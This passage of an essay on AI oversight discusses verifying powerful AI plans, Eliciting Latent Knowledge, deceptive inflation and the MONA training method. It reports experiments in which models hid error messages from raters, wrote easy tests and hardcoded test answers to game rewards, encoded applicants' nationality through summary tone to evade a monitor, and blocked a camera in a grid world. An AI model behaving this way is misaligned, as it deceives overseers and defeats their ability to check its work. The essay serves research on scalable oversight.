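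People might not notice these critical steps. Most of the original model's substitutes looked reasonable, and many would seem to a human reader interchangeable with the trained model's choices, yet together they ruined the answers. This could just mean that language models are oddly sensitive to wording. A person who understood the mathematics might continue equally well from either version.

### Effects nobody can work out in advance

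Even someone who understands every step of a plan may not know what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people cannot tell whether a superhuman system's output is safe by inspecting it, because its effects depend on a world they only partly understand. He imagines that people in the thirteenth century, shown the design of an air conditioner, couldn't work out why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they don't know. He thinks human minds are also poorly understood, so a plan for influencing people might work for reasons they could not see.

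Yudkowsky applies this to what he calls pivotal acts, actions large enough to end the danger from other AI systems. A pivotal act that people couldn't carry out today would rely on facts about the world that the AI knows and they don't, so they couldn't work out all the act's results. If they could, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than people in that area. He concludes that no output is both safe for people to approve after checking it and powerful enough to save the world. MIRI's edited version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, keeps this argument.

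Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that it fits badly with experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. He also thinks AI systems might build up scientific knowledge in a way people would recognise, and that many smaller contributions could reduce the danger without any pivotal act. But he agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful, misaligned systems were already running. He also says his main hopes don't depend on checking being easy.

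John Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that he and Christiano disagree mainly because they differ on how easy checking is. According to a comment on that post, the intuition that checking is easier comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly by definition. Another commenter had a more encouraging experience with ordinary products, where learning more about popular items had mostly revealed good design ideas that the commenter had missed.

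The air conditioner helps to show where each side is right. A medieval buyer could switch the machine on and feel cold air within minutes, without knowing any physics. Much of research and development relies on checks like this, in which engineers build something, measure what it does and fix it. But such a test can miss slow or distant harms. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they did not burn or poison people. Engineers understood the machines well throughout, but it was 1974 before chemists published the argument that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

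Christiano's reply is therefore strongest when people can try an action on a small scale, see its effects soon and reverse it. When the effects are delayed or the first attempt is irreversible, people have to judge the action before they have any results, and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in those cases.

### When the visible steps leave something out

An AI system may know something that its partner cannot see. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond, while the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owner would understand every frame of the video and still believe the diamond was there. The AI might know it was gone if it had learned to predict events inside the vault.

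The owner could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but two different rules would fit the training examples. The AI could report what it knows, or it could predict what the owner would believe after watching the video. The two rules give different answers only when a thief has fooled the camera, and the owner cannot label those cases correctly. Better cameras would catch more thieves, but the AI could then learn to predict what an owner with better cameras would believe.

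Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and, for each, describe a case in which it might fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary models will learn the second rule. Burns and colleagues' student models did pick up some of their supervisors' mistakes, which is a small step towards that rule.

Training can also teach an AI to create such a gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that types commands to install graphics software while a rater sees only a log. Two attempts fail. The first log shows an error message, but the second looks clean because the agent told the computer to discard error messages. The rater prefers the second attempt, so training makes the agent more likely to hide errors.

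Suppose the installation works 70% of the time, whether or not the agent hides errors, and the rater gives 1 for a clean log and 0 for an error message. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.7, and one that hides them averages 1. Warning the rater doesn't solve the problem. A rater who thought every agent hid its errors would give each clean log only 0.7, the chance that the installation worked. Agents that hid errors would then average 0.7, but an agent that left them visible would average 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The rater needs either to see whether the agent discarded anything or to run the software.

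Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up too much true value to make a good impression. For example, suppose an installation always works, but its log is so short that the rater is only 60% sure it succeeded. A detailed log would remove the doubt but reduce the true value of the work from 1 to 0.9. Training would favour the detailed log because its reward would be 0.9 instead of 0.6.

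If developers know exactly what raters see and how they interpret it, they can sometimes correct for both problems. But Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity can remain however much feedback developers collect. If a good result and a bad one always produce the same log, developers cannot tell from the ratings how much better the good one is. More time wouldn't help either, because the rater sees only the log, whereas the assessors in the study by Wen and colleagues could see the whole program.

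A partner may also fail to notice what a model chose not to do. If a model does worse work than it could and doesn't say so, a partner might understand and continue every step without seeing that a better idea was left out. Developers can look for withheld effort by comparing results on similar tasks, but reading the work more carefully may not reveal it.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

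Developers could address some of these limits if they stopped training systems to find actions whose benefits people can't foresee. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the actions people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight. Scalable oversight is meant to widen that area, while MONA is meant to remove the system's incentive to leave it.

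In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for all the later rewards it leads to. Under MONA, later rewards don't count:

score for an action = immediate reward + approval

The *approval* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens. An agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only steps that the overseer expects to be worthwhile.

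In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 1 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the easy tests have no advantage.

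The real results fitted this pattern. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and got high measured scores, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With the same feedback, MONA produced lower measured scores and better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, which makes the starting point somewhat artificial.

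In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

The ordinarily trained model made nearly perfect decisions and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For an applicant earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio if the applicant was Welsh, but included a warning that hardly any disposable income was left if the applicant was English. The MONA model's decisions were correct about 70% of the time and did not change with the applicant's nationality.

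The researchers also tried a simple grid world, in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

Approval stops working as intended if it depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on how well that decision turned out. The model writing the summaries again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model acted on it.

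A senior in tandem training might also learn to steer its junior into a shortcut, much as a chess senior tricks a weak opponent into a mistake. The junior's success therefore doesn't show that the senior has influenced it only in ways people would accept. A commenter on *MONA* raised this possibility about a similar method for training a model's reasoning.

Farquhar and colleagues compare several ways of deciding on approval. One of the safest is for overseers to approve an action only if they could finish the task themselves from there. They could instead approve an action if they can see why it would help the agent finish the task, which allows more ambitious plans. Overseers could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but traders might correctly predict that a summary will lead to profitable loans without mentioning that it does so by revealing nationality.

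MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The programming model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also still gain by making an action look better than it is. It can discard error messages with one command, and an overseer who never sees that command could keep rewarding it. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Even then, a harmful plan might look good at every step, or a model might pursue goals that this training did not give it.

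### What the restriction costs

In the second game of their 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with its 37th move. Top players at first thought it might be a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because overseers would not have predicted its value.

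Go has an exact measure of success, so excluding the move would have brought no benefit. Most work has no such measure. When a strategy baffles people but earns a high reward, they may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward.

An agent trained with MONA could still outperform people. It could take approved actions faster and on a larger scale, or think of a new plan and explain why it would work. But it would lose the good actions that nobody can justify to the overseer in advance. The arguments about game trees and unforeseen effects suggest that such actions exist, but they don't show how much of a future system's value would come from those actions.

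The experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers designed each task to contain a trick. In the loan task, MONA reduced measured accuracy by about 30 percentage points, all of which had come from information the model was not supposed to use. In the programming task, it improved the work. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on them at all, and the core team has since moved on to other projects.

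How much performance the agent loses will also depend on how good the approval is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal approval in the grid world with approval from a trained model. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, and the agent may have needed more training. Farquhar and colleagues had found that an agent with inaccurate approval could still do well without cheating if it was allowed to look a few steps ahead, but that it cheated again if it looked too far ahead.

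### Would developers accept the cost?

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage. They expected that developers might need it once AI systems could cheat without anyone noticing. In their blog post, they hope that a coalition will support systems designed to be good enough instead of as powerful as possible, provided people can still have the benefits they want. They call this hope a gamble.

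One commenter on *MONA* asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked so well. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that AI companies miss many good ideas. He added that MONA often lowers the reward developers measure, and that there was not yet enough serious reward hacking to justify that reduction.

In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar predicts that political and perhaps regulatory pressure will make it hard for companies to release agents that their own monitors keep catching misbehaving. But this pressure depends on the monitors catching the misbehavior, and a company using the ordinarily trained loan model would have seen excellent decisions and almost no warnings.

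Developers who can see a problem may find it easier to fix each instance than to change how they train. If they can't see it, they will notice only that MONA lowers the score. They might discover MONA's benefit by measuring something the training did not reward, such as how often each model's code causes faults in the year after release. They wouldn't need to know what the ordinary model was doing wrong, but they would have to train both models and wait.

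Companies may also refuse a restriction that would benefit everyone else. Suppose a strategy that people can't foresee earns a company 10 in 99 of every 100 uses and causes damage of 2,000 in the other. On average, each use earns 9.9 and causes damage of 20, so the world would be better off without it. But a company that pays for only a tenth of the damage still expects to gain 7.9 per use. It would have a financial reason to accept the restriction only if it paid for about half the damage or more.
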